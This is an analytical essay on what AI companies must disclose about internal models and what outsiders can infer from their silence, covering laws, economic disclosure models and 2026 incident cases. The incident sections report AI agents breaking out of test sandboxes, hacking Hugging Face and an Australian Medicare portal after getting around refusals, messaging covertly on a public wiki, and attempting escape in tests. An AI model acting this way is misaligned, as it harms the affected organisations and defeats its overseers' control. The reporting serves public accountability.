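| Capabilities | How internal models differ from public ones, their test scores and their share of the computing power | Rivals learn the company's strategy and speed up their own work | Publish later or in general terms, and give regulators the details |
| Usage | What the models do, how long they work unsupervised and who reviews their changes | Rivals learn the company's methods, and the public may object to them | Publish a summary and show the rest to trusted outsiders |
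| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors its models and tests its safeguards | Attackers, or the models themselves, learn how to evade the safeguards | Redact the public version and send the full one securely |
| Governance | Who can use the models, for what, and how the company handles problems | Weak procedures become public, or companies excuse their own by pointing to worse ones | Keep detailed reviews confidential |

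Charnock and colleagues cover models that do important work inside a company even if customers can use them too. This is sensible because a public model can be riskier inside the company, where it may have fewer restrictions and access to the code for the next model.

They would have companies report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of the models changed significantly. For companies unwilling to answer every question, they pick out four priorities: what safeguards are in place, what worrying behaviour the company watches for and how it would respond, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, and how much of the work on training new models a human expert reviews.

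The question about how far internal models are ahead of released ones would be the most useful for judging what remains undisclosed. In the example, the company would probably have to report a jump in the model's biological abilities in its answer, but not the method for changing the virus. Outsiders would also get regular information about the gap between internal and released models, which they now learn about mainly when a company announces a result.

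Charnock and colleagues admit that outsiders would struggle to check such reports. They think companies have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could later be used against them. That seems too optimistic about companies that are behind their rivals or whose internal models have done something embarrassing. Charnock and colleagues mention METR's access to four companies' internal models as a better way to verify the claims.

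### Voluntary promises

Safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework almost two years before California passed SB 53. Under that law, a large developer can now be fined for breaking its own framework.

The company still writes the framework and can change it, but it must publish any material change, and the reasons for it, within 30 days. Promising to tell the government about every dangerous discovery exposes a company to a legal risk that vaguer wording would avoid, so its lawyers have a reason to keep the wording vague.

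The federal government has relied on requests. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order that encourages developers to give the government and some operators of critical infrastructure access to advanced models 30 days before release. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that an earlier draft proposed 90 days. OpenAI and Anthropic called the order an important step, according to Fortune (2026). Early access would help officials learn what a model can do before customers get it, but the 30-day timeline doesn't apply to models that a company never plans to release.

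The government kept the details of this arrangement private. In a letter of 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates urged the White House to publish the framework behind it. Without the text, outsiders can't tell what developers have agreed to show the government.

On 29 September Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a separate White House accord. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. An auditor or board member might hear about the virus through the accord, but the accord does not oblige companies to tell a public authority.

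### Anthropic's duties to its investors

Anthropic took on further duties when it listed its shares in November 2026. In the United States, a listed company must file annual and quarterly reports. It must also report certain events, such as a change of chief executive, within four business days, but the list of events does not include a discovery by one of its models.

American law does not require a listed company to publish every material fact, meaning one that a reasonable investor would probably consider important. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not break the main rule against securities fraud, though a half-truth can. The rules are stricter for a prospectus, the document a company publishes when it first sells shares to the public. It must describe the main risks and any known trends likely to affect the business, and investors can sue over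 a material omission. Anthropic would therefore face stricter disclosure rules for a serious capability it knew about before it listed than for one it found the following week.

An undisclosed capability can be a material fact. The nearest precedent is a mining case. In November 1963 Texas Gulf Sulphur drilled into an extremely rich deposit in Ontario, then kept quiet for months while it bought the surrounding land. In 1968 a federal appeals court accepted that the company had a good business reason for its silence, but held that the drilling result was material, so employees who knew about it should not have bought shares. The company had also issued a statement playing down rumours of the find, and a court later found that statement misleading.

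By the same reasoning, Anthropic could keep quiet about a model that halves the cost of training the next one, but staff who knew about it couldn't trade the company's shares. If Anthropic told investors that AI had not doubled the pace of its research when its data showed that it had, it could be liable for misleading them. Exaggeration is also riskier than it was before the listing, because a post like Amodei's about the "molecular machine" could now affect Anthropic's own share price.

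Most theorems would be immaterial because they have almost no effect on a large company's profits. The virus result would be material only if it threatened the business, for example by forcing Anthropic to delay an important model. Securities law protects people who buy shares, so a discovery could be very dangerous to the public and still be immaterial.

### Can the biologist speak up?

If the company stays silent, an employee may be the only person who can tell the authorities. SB 53 forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. It also forbids contracts that would prevent such reports. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

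The law also makes it easier for employees to win in court. An employee has to show only that the report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by the higher standard of "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have punished the employee even without the report.

But this protection covers only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The biologist in the example was doing research, so she probably wouldn't qualify. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected violations of the law, but it might not help her because the company may not have broken any law.

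SB 53 protects the employees it covers only when they report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with power to deal with the problem. It doesn't protect them if they tell a journalist or publish the evidence. It also offers no reward for coming forward, and an employee who wins a lawsuit may still find it hard to get another job in a small industry.

New York left whistleblower protection out of the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois included it in its law, and McDonald Hopkins' *Big tech, meet big oversight* explains that companies there will have to tell every employee about these rights and that the law also changes the state's general Whistleblower Act. The EU's whistleblower directive is broader in one respect, since it also covers contractors and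 sometimes protects people who go public. But it applies to violations of the AI Act, so, like California's general law, it is weak when no rule requires disclosure.

Anthropic's listing gave its staff another protection, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 forbids listed companies from punishing employees who report suspected securities fraud. This covered employees who reported that they believed the company was misleading investors about a model, but not those who were worried only about public safety.

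### The case against wider duties

Lawmakers could close the largest gap by requiring companies to report, within a few days, any dangerous discovery by an internal model. Companies have several reasons to object.

One worry is that reports could give away trade secrets. This is serious for public reports, because a rival might infer from even a rough figure for internal computing power that a new model was coming. Charnock and colleagues warn that the rival might then speed up its own work, which could make everybody less safe. The worry is much weaker for a confidential report to a regulator. Existing laws limit access to the summaries on internal use, and a company could report on the virus without explaining how it trained its model.

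The information hazard is harder to deal with. If a company announced that a model had found a way to make a common virus more lethal, hostile governments and terrorists would learn that such a method exists and might look for it with models of their own. Even a confidential report creates another copy that someone could steal. But the report could leave out the method and describe only the kind of danger it poses and who has access to it. Officials would then know enough to ask questions in person, which seems safer than leaving the whole decision to a company with a product to sell.

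Companies also complain about cost, especially when each state has its own rules. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls the state laws an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine describes the same three laws as "substantially harmonized" and, in effect, a national standard. The shared definitions support the second view, though companies still face different deadlines and regulators. *Landmark laws for AI transparency* (Shen and Lim) notes that Anthropic was an early supporter of SB 53 but would prefer consistent federal rules. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost of their proposal to come from setting up the system, but they don't estimate the amount. The cost is unlikely to be a heavy burden for companies with revenue above $500 million that already write system cards.

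More worryingly, reporting duties might discourage companies from looking for problems. A company that must report every assessment can avoid having to report bad news by making fewer assessments. The existing laws have this weakness, because the confidential summaries cover only the assessments a company has made. Lawmakers could reduce it by specifying which tests a company must run on its internal models, and how often. Those tests would catch dangers that officials had anticipated, but would probably miss a discovery that neither officials nor the company expected.

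## What can be inferred when a company says nothing?

Companies may legally keep quiet about most of what their models can do, so outsiders often have to reason from silence. Silence is evidence against a capability only to the extent that a company with that capability would have disclosed it. For example, a company would probably announce a proof that P = NP, so a long silence is good evidence that it doesn't have one. But it would probably not announce that its model had found a way to make a common virus more lethal, so its silence is almost no evidence that the model hasn't.

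### Bayes' rule and the chance of an announcement

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of new evidence, can be applied to a company's silence. If 50 of 100 companies have a certain capability, and each of those 50 has a 90% chance of disclosing it, about 45 will disclose it and 5 will stay silent. The 50 companies without the capability have nothing to announce, so they are silent too. Only 5 of the 55 silent companies, or 9%, have the capability. If the chance of disclosure is only 30%, 35 of the 85 silent companies have it, or 41%.

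In general, let *p* be the probability of the capability before the silence, and *d* the chance that a company with the capability would have disclosed it by now. The probability after the silence is

*p*(1 − *d*) / (*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*).

| Probability before the silence | If *d* is 90% | If *d* is 60% | If *d* is 30% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 7% |
| 50% | 9% | 29% | 41% |
| 90% | 47% | 78% | 86% |

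Two people can therefore agree on how to interpret a company's silence and still disagree about whether it has a capability. Someone who was 90% sure beforehand that the company had it should still put the chance at about 50%, even if the company usually announces such things.

The chance of disclosure also grows with time. Suppose a company with a finished result has a 10% chance of announcing it in any given week. After seven weeks, roughly the time OpenAI held its Yang–Mills proof, there is still a 48% chance that it has said nothing. If the probability that the company had a result was 50% at the start, seven weeks of silence lowers it only to 32%. A year of silence lowers it to below 1%.

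But this assumes that the company means to publish eventually. If there is a 20% chance that a company with such a result would keep it secret for good, the probability that the company has one stays above about 17%, however long it says nothing.

The formula also assumes that companies without the capability say nothing, which isn't always true. Anthropic said that Claude Opus 5.5 fell short of its CB-2 threshold for help with novel biological weapons. Suppose a model is equally likely to have reached such a threshold or not, and that a developer has a 60% chance of disclosing that its model fell short but a 30% chance of disclosing that it reached the threshold. If the model card doesn't mention the threshold, the probability that the model reached it rises from 50% to 64%. Outsiders can learn more when a report omits a subject it normally covers than when a company is generally silent.

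### The unravelling argument

Outsiders rarely know how likely a company is to disclose what it has. Economists have an argument, usually called unravelling, that the chance should be close to 100% under the right conditions.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) shows what a buyer can infer from a seller's silence, using the example of a closed box that holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in the box. He may stay silent, but he can't lie. If he says nothing, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have said "at least three" and charged more. Similarly, a seller who says "at least six" must have exactly six, because with seven he would have said "at least seven".

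The argument also applies to companies. Suppose firms' values are spread evenly from 0 to 1, with higher values perhaps reflecting more impressive models. Investors can't see these values, so they price each silent firm at the average value of all silent firms. If no firm discloses, the average is 0.5, so every firm worth more than that gains by disclosing. The remaining silent firms then average 0.25, so those worth more than 0.25 disclose too. The average falls to 0.125, and this continues until every firm worth more than 0 has a reason to disclose.

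Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reaches the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal facts about a product. The buyer assumes that the salesman withholds a fact only if it is very unfavourable, a response Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism". The salesman therefore does best to disclose everything.

In another version, the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest one reported. By this reasoning, when OpenAI chose ten mathematical advances to publish in the summer of 2026, outsiders should have assumed that its other results at the time were no better than the weakest of the ten.

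Strict scepticism can lead to estimates that are too low. In September OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems. A strict sceptic would have taken this to mean barely more than 100. In October the company published 372 families of results. The two counts measure slightly different things, and the model may have solved more problems in between, but the sceptic's estimate was probably too low.

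Companies don't always make the strongest claim they truthfully could, because the argument depends on several premises that often fail:

- The company tells the truth, and outsiders can check what it discloses.
- Disclosure costs nothing.
- Outsiders know that the company has the information.
- The company always benefits when outsiders think more highly of its capabilities.
- Outsiders are sceptical enough to treat silence as bad news.

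In mathematics, Lean meets the first premise unusually well because anyone can run the check, but the premise is harder to meet in other fields. Grossman points out that a doctor would need to give a patient years of medical training to explain his contribution to the study of ulcers. He could simply say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world", but nobody could verify it. Like the doctor's claim, a company's claim that its model has good scientific judgement is harder to verify than a count of apples.

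Milgrom acknowledges that his basic model takes verification to an extreme. In it, the buyer can check both the facts the salesman reports and his statement "I have reported everything I know". No AI company can currently prove such a statement about its internal models.

### Disclosure costs and missing evidence

In 1983 the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia modeled disclosure with a fixed cost, such as an auditor's fee or an advantage given to rivals. With the same evenly spread firms and a cost of 0.2, a firm discloses only when its value minus 0.2 is at least as high as the price investors would give it if it stayed silent.

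Let *T* be the value at which a firm is indifferent between speaking and staying silent. The silent firms are those between 0 and *T*, so their average value is *T*/2. This gives

*T* − 0.2 = *T*/2,

so *T* is 0.4. Every firm worth less than 0.4 stays silent, and investors price the silent firms at 0.2.

Companies withhold more when disclosure costs more. *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a set of Stanford University notes by Smith, shows that no company discloses once the cost reaches the gap between the best possible value and the average. In this example, that gap is 0.5.

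*Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) describes a later result of Verrecchia's in which firms disclose more readily when their information is more precise, because withholding precise information hurts them more. If this holds for AI companies, they should be quicker to announce a theorem with a finished Lean proof than an ambiguous laboratory result of similar importance.

Managers also withhold information that would change the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings, so cost can't be the whole explanation for silence. In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) argues that some managers have no such information and can't prove that they have none, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for them.

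Suppose a firm holds evidence of its value with probability 0.8. The firms without evidence are worth 0.5 on average and have to stay silent. A firm with evidence speaks if its value is above *T*, which must equal the average value of all the silent firms:

*T* = (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × *T* × *T*/2) / (0.2 + 0.8*T*).

This simplifies to 4*T*² + 2*T* − 1 = 0, so *T* is about 0.31. Firms that know they are worth less than 0.31 say nothing. About 45% of the silent firms have nothing to report, and the other 55% are hiding weak results.

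A developer can also lack evidence about its own model. Anthropic would have lacked it if Jarred Sumner had given up after Claude's first failures on the Riemann hypothesis. Smith thinks Dye's disclosure model suits biotechnology companies because outsiders can't predict when their trial results will arrive. It probably suits AI discoveries for the same reason.

In both models, the firms that choose to stay silent are the weak ones. If AI companies behaved the same way, their silence would reassure anyone worried about hidden capabilities. But the most capable firms in these models disclose their results partly because disclosing a strong result harms them no more than disclosing a weak one.

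### When the strongest capabilities cost the most to reveal

A company may lose much more by revealing a dangerous ability than a harmless one. An announcement could alarm regulators, delay a product or show criminals what is possible. Smith also warns against treating the loss from disclosure as constant when the information could affect competition.

The following example is invented, not taken from a published model. Firms' values are again spread evenly from 0 to 1. Disclosure is free for firms worth up to 0.7. Firms worth more have dangerous abilities, and disclosure costs them 0.6. Let *s* be the price investors put on a silent firm.

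1. A firm worth 0.7 or less speaks if its value is above *s*.
2. A firm worth more than 0.7 would keep its value minus 0.6 after speaking, which is at most 0.4. If *s* is above 0.4, all these firms stay silent.
3. The silent firms are then those from 0 to *s*, which average *s*/2, and those from 0.7 to 1, which average 0.85.
4. The price of silence must equal the average of both groups together, so *s* = (*s* × *s*/2 + 0.3 × 0.85) / (*s* + 0.3).
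5. This simplifies to *s*² + 0.6*s* − 0.51 = 0, so *s* is about 0.47. That is above 0.4, as step 2 required.

Firms worth less than about 0.47 or more than 0.7 stay silent, and those in between speak. About 77% of all firms are silent and 30% are worth more than 0.7, so this top group makes up about 39% of the silent firms.

A randomly chosen firm has a 30% chance of belonging to the top group. If it stays silent, the chance rises to 39%, so silence is weak evidence of a dangerous capability. The price of 0.47 is misleading because it looks like the value of an ordinary firm, but the silent firms are a mix of weak and very strong ones.

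Full disclosure is also possible with these numbers. If investors assumed that any silent firm was worthless, even a firm worth just over 0.7 would rather speak and keep 0.1 than stay silent and be valued at nothing. A cost above 0.7 would rule this out without changing the 0.47 or the 39%. At a lower cost, outsiders' suspicion can affect whether the strongest firms speak.

### Investors, rivals and regulators

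*Voluntary disclosure with a strategic opponent* (Wagenhofer, 1990) studies a firm with two audiences. Investors reward good news, but an opponent, such as a rival, may respond to it by harming the firm. In Smith's summary of the model, the opponent is more likely to act when the news is better, and the firm may disclose "only moderate values". The illustration above produces the same pattern. A weak firm stays silent to hide its weakness, and a strong firm stays silent to avoid provoking the opponent.

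The same result can please an AI company's investors, alarm regulators and teach rivals. For example, OpenAI's decision to grade GPT-6 Astra as Critical in computer security was good publicity but brought costly safeguards.

*The Effects of Disclosure Regulation of an Innovative Firm*, a working paper on a company that has found a cheaper way to make something, explains that news of the improvement discourages the competitor, while any details the competitor can copy help it catch up. An AI company can often avoid the second effect by announcing a result and withholding the method. OpenAI did this in October, when it published its manuscripts but not its prompts or the name of the model. A company's silence about its methods is therefore much weaker evidence than its silence about its results.

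A company also has less to lose from disclosing if its rivals would act anyway. Smith describes a 1990 model by Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton in which an established firm worries that good news will attract a new competitor. If the competitor will probably enter the market whatever the firm says, the firm might as well disclose the news and please its investors. By the same logic, OpenAI and Anthropic lose little by revealing progress on a goal the other is already pursuing, but would lose more by revealing something their competitors hadn't thought to try.

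Having more companies doesn't guarantee more disclosure. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, find that when disclosure is a burden, each informed party may reveal less if others are likely to reveal more, so adding an informed party can leave the audience worse off. When concealment is the burden, the opposite happens under some conditions, which would make information from several companies more reliable.

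A company may keep even harmless good news private. Harbaugh and To (2005), in *False Modesty*, argue that reporting a modest success can make someone look mediocre, because mediocre people have the most to gain by reporting it. They tested the idea by examining when academics call themselves "Dr" or "Professor" in voicemail greetings and course syllabuses. A leading developer might therefore not announce a result that a start-up would advertise, so its silence about small results is less informative.

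Companies can also choose when to disclose information. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2012), in *Not Only What But also When*, show that the market can interpret a later disclosure more favourably than an earlier one, which may give a company a reason to wait. Ebert, Schäfer and Schneider (2022) find that the risk that information will leak can instead lead some managers to disclose it first.

### Are people sceptical enough of silence?

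Unravelling can also fail because the audience doesn't draw the sceptical conclusion. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in a laboratory game. A sender with private information could disclose it truthfully or stay silent, and a receiver then had to act on whatever the sender had disclosed. Both played for cash, and their earnings depended partly on each other's decisions.

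Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, as the theory predicts when receivers aren't fully sceptical. Many receivers weren't sceptical enough. Their actions and stated beliefs both suggested that they overestimated how favourable the withheld information was.

The senders' beliefs about how receivers would act were accurate on average, and senders who expected more trusting receivers tended to withhold more. This makes it unlikely that the senders were just confused by the game.

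The receivers' mistakes were clearest when they got no repeated feedback. Shoppers sometimes get this feedback by buying a product and finding out what the seller didn't mention. People who follow AI companies have few chances to correct a mistaken view of what silence means, because they seldom learn what was behind a particular silence, and when they do, it may be months later.

A laboratory game is only rough evidence about investors and regulators, who have more time, more money at stake and professional advisers. In the game, senders withheld bad news, so receivers who thought too little about the senders' motives overestimated quality. When AI companies have reasons to hide their strongest capabilities, the same mistake may lead people to underestimate what the companies have.

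### Where silence is informative

Silence is most informative about famous open problems in pure mathematics, because a company gets credit for solving one, outsiders can check the proof, and a rival may publish first. A few weeks of silence mean little because companies need time to verify and write up their results. But if a year passed without a claim on P versus NP, that would be strong evidence that no AI company had a proof it believed. Silence is much weaker evidence about minor theorems, which nobody may have time to write up, and about mathematics that could break encryption.

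In biology, what we can infer from silence depends on how far the work has progressed. A company could not hide a nearly finished medicine for long, because large clinical trials involve regulators, hospitals and many patients. But it could easily keep an early drug candidate secret until the patent application became public, so silence is weak evidence that it has none.

Silence about dangerous biology is even weaker evidence, except when a developer leaves out a threshold decision that it normally reports. Wider legal duties to disclose would make silence more informative, but not fully reliable. *Voluntary Disclosure and the Duty to Disclose* (Dye, 2013) assumes that firms weigh the costs and benefits of obeying such a duty, including the penalty if they are caught. California's penalty is at most $1 million per violation, so a large AI company might find silence cheaper than disclosure.

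What outsiders can infer from a company's silence about software flaws depends on what it would do with any it found. A company that wants flaws fixed has to tell the maintainers, and the repairs eventually become public. Its silence during the usual 90 days before publication therefore shows very little, but several years of silence would be good evidence that it had not found and reported hundreds of serious flaws in Linux. Somebody who wants to use flaws in attacks has no reason to tell anyone, so a lack of reports is poor evidence that nobody is stockpiling them.

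Silence is least informative about capabilities that are worth more when kept secret. These include most military uses, a cheaper way to train models, and a forecasting system that beats the market. A company with a much better training method can benefit from it without publishing anything, and announcing it would encourage rivals to look for the same method. A company's silence should therefore hardly change anyone's estimate of whether it has such a method.

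## How have undisclosed results and incidents come to light?

Outsiders can also study cases in which something a company hadn't disclosed became public. In the best documented cases of 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. The developers didn't intend this, but the incidents are evidence of what their models can do, because the agents got into systems that people were using.

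### Hugging Face and the unknown intruder

Hugging Face runs a website where programmers share AI models and data. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents reached some of its internal data and several of its credentials, such as access keys, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and reported it to the police. It announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The company could tell that AI agents were responsible, but not who was running them or which model they used.

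The intruders at Hugging Face were OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be taking a test of hacking ability in an isolated environment. OpenAI didn't know this either when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the intruders had reached any of OpenAI's data.

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on 19 July led the company's staff to suspicious activity on its own network. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved. Hugging Face had already replaced two of these credentials after the break-in, so the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

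OpenAI disclosed the incident soon after making the connection, but it had missed earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it wasn't supposed to. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken over an internal service. They repaired it, and the tests resumed two days later. OpenAI accepts that some of these signals could have led to an earlier response.

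A company can therefore have evidence of an incident in its records for weeks before anyone there understands it. During that time, outsiders can't tell whether the company is concealing the incident or hasn't yet understood it.

OpenAI's first admission was also incomplete. On 28 July it added that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests, and said it would keep notifying the services directly. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to review only the agents' behaviour from 7 to 13 July. The review therefore excluded two other incidents that OpenAI's agents had caused in May and June, which the public didn't yet know about.

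### What the companies found in their own records

The Hugging Face intrusion prompted Anthropic to review its tests. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents* reports that the review found three cases in which Claude models had reached the open internet from misconfigured test environments and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The incidents went back to April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. If Anthropic didn't know about them before the review, it disclosed them within two weeks of finding out.

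Anthropic reported more incidents in October. Its models had exploited software flaws, submitted real forms on websites and got around limits on their access to data and tools. The company said these cases had little impact and involved no customer data, according to Ta Nea's *OpenAI και Anthropic έφτιαξαν μοντέλα AI που τρέμουν να βγάλουν στην αγορά* (2026).

OpenAI discovered through its own review that an internal model had breached an Australian government website. On 18 June (19 June in Australia), the model was researching public spending on medicine when it got around repeated refusals and entered a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. It reached internal file names, parts of the portal's program files and settings, and aggregate health statistics, some of them not public. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had seen patient records.

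The dates are unusually precise because a senator asked for the government's correspondence, and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of it in parliament on 23 November. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the sequence from these documents. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia, the agency in charge of the portal, at a public mailbox for reporting security flaws. Nobody at the agency read the message until the next afternoon.

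The agency confirmed the flaw on 15 September, told the country's signals intelligence agency and took the portal offline. The prime minister's office learned of the flaw on 19 September, and the public learned of it on 24 September.

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* repeats the 84-day figure that most reports used. That figure counts from the American date of the breach to the Australian date of the email, so the true delay was about 83 days. OpenAI was unaware of the breach for up to 54 of those days and knew about it for at least 29.

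ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'* reports that OpenAI said it was "validating and investigating the facts" between the discovery and the email. This is a good reason to delay a public report, but a weak reason not to warn the portal's owner. A short private message on 12 August would have revealed nothing to criminals, and the portal stayed online with the flaw for another 34 days.

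The victim of an incident may also want to delay disclosure, and some of the remaining delay in this case suited the government. On 16 September OpenAI published a policy for reporting misbehaviour by its models, along with six examples, which did not include the Medicare breach. The policy sets a slower process for cases that affect another organisation. Two days later, ministerial staff were worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. The agency's security chief wrote that he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything about the breach unless both sides consented.

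### The German wiki and the Gemini case

Outsiders discovered the other incident that OpenAI's reviewers hadn't covered. Starting in May, agents made more than 15,000 edits to DseWiki, a German-language site for programmers, and used it to exchange messages about their tasks. Anyone can edit the site, and OpenAI disputes that its agents hacked it.

Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and the researcher Cormac Slade Byrd found the messages in late August while looking for signs of unauthorised agents. About half of the usernames, including "OpenAIResearcher", seemed to refer to OpenAI. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Rogue Agents Hacked German Wiki Before Hugging Face Fiasco* relays the Reuters report that made the case public on 4 September. OpenAI confirmed the next day that its agents were responsible.

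Reuters reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI agents hacked a German wiki, posted 18,000 times*, the researchers think the company found out in June, because visitors from internet addresses associated with OpenAI looked at the site that month and the agents' posts then fell sharply. This is suggestive, but a visit by one or two employees doesn't show that anyone senior knew.

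OpenAI said it had regarded the episode as misalignment, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions, similar to examples in its earlier safety reports. The company had treated such cases as research findings, which it could publish whenever it liked. It now accepts that it needs standards for when to report them.

Reuters also reported that some OpenAI employees wanted a closer investigation but met resistance, including from the company's lawyers. OpenAI says the claim about its lawyers is false, according to Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*. Outsiders can't tell who is right without internal messages like the ones the Australian parliament obtained.

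Google confirmed in September, after a press report, that its Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies in May. It is unclear when Google itself found out.

| Case (all 2026) | Who revealed it | Start | Developer knew | Public | Start to publication | Developer's knowledge to publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---:|---:|
| Hugging Face | The victim | 11 July | 20 July | 16 July; OpenAI's admission 21 July | 5 days; 10 to the admission | 1 day, to the admission |
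| Three organisations breached by Claude | Anthropic's review | April | After 16 July | 30 July | 91–120 days | At most 14 days |
| Medicare portal | OpenAI's review, then the government | 19 June | By 12 August | 24 September | 97 days | At least 43 days |
| German wiki | Outside researchers and Reuters | Late May | Between June and August | 4 September | About 100 days | Weeks, perhaps 3 months |
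| Three companies entered by Gemini | The press | May | Unclear | September | 93–152 days | Unclear |

The table uses Australian dates for Medicare, and gives ranges where only the month is known. The Hugging Face intrusion is the only case that became public within three months of its start, and the only one in which the victim is known to have identified the intrusion on its own and announced it. Services Australia didn't notice that anyone had entered its portal. A moderator of the German wiki was deleting the agents' pages in June, but the incident became public only after researchers went looking for it.

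OpenAI announced its Yang–Mills proof itself, after almost seven weeks. Nobody else could have announced it, because the proof had not affected anyone. Military uses of Claude and Grok became public through leaks, a contract dispute and a lawsuit.

### What employees told Axios

Employees can reveal results and incidents that never affect an outsider. On 26 September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had behaved in ways independent evaluators would consider problematic. The Free Press Journal reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic Probe Tens Of Thousands Of AI Model Security Incidents* that many of these incidents weren't public and most were not known to have caused harm.

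The tens of thousands of incidents include tests in which staff deliberately provoke a model to misbehave, so not all of them are break-ins like the one in Australia. In one such test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its isolated environment in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 attempts, even if none succeeded.

On 24 November, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) reported a broader claim from more than two dozen sources familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. They said rapid advances in science, computer security and AI research, as well as mathematics, had made the models difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. According to the article, many employees no longer believed the models could be released safely.

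The sources described a debate over whether to keep future models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. Some thought the control problems could be solved, while others weren't convinced. Several employees feared that executives would put profit before safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Anthropic had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security. In the responses Axios quotes, neither company disputes that its unreleased models are far ahead.

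More than two dozen sources are unlikely to have invented this debate, so their accounts are good evidence that it is taking place. These accounts are also fairly good evidence that staff who know the internal models are impressed by those models. The Riemann proof and OpenAI's mathematical manuscripts, which anyone can inspect, fit the sources' description.

The article is much weaker evidence about the size of the gap. "Far more powerful" could mean that a model does the same tasks more reliably or that it does tasks no public model can do. Axios's examples are the Riemann proof, OpenAI's mathematical proofs and the Hugging Face intrusion, all of which were already public. The article doesn't describe a new drug, a physical discovery or a new method of attack. The sources may know of such things but be unable to mention them without revealing who they are.

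The sources may not be independent either. If 20 people heard about the same demonstration, they provide only one piece of evidence. Worried employees are more likely than satisfied ones to call a journalist, and some may hope that publicity will slow development. Others may own shares that rise in value when the public believes that powerful secret models exist. Axios had good reason to withhold the names, since California's SB 53 doesn't protect staff who take a concern to the press, but readers can't judge the motives of anonymous sources.

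An earlier Axios prediction shows how such reports can mislead. In January 2025 two of its founders wrote that a company, probably OpenAI, would soon announce "PhD-level super-agents" that could truly replace human workers. Futurism's *Rumors Swirl That OpenAI Is About to Reveal a "PhD-Level" Human-Tier Intelligence* noted that Axios had just announced a partnership with OpenAI, and that the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown had complained of "vague AI hype" on social media. Within a few weeks OpenAI released two useful agents, one for using websites and one for writing research reports, but they didn't replace many workers.

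The November article has many more sources and better evidence than that column. But company insiders may still be better at reporting that a new model exists than at predicting what it will achieve outside the company.

### Two long secrets in cryptography

The delays of 2026 are short compared with some in the history of cryptography, the study of codes and ciphers.

Public-key cryptography lets people communicate secretly without first agreeing on a secret key. Each person publishes one key, which anyone can use to lock a message, and keeps a second key private to unlock it. In 1970 James Ellis of the British intelligence agency GCHQ showed that such a system was possible in principle. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical version in 1973. In 1974 another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, found a way for two people to agree on a secret key over a line that others can hear.

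Within a few years, academics in the United States rediscovered all three ideas, which now protect most internet traffic. GCHQ didn't acknowledge its own work until December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis died.

The other secret was a method of attack called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then compares the results to work out the key. IBM's researchers knew the method by 1974, while designing the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard (DES), and made the cipher resistant to it. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, two Israeli cryptographers, published the method in 1990 and found that DES withstood it surprisingly well.

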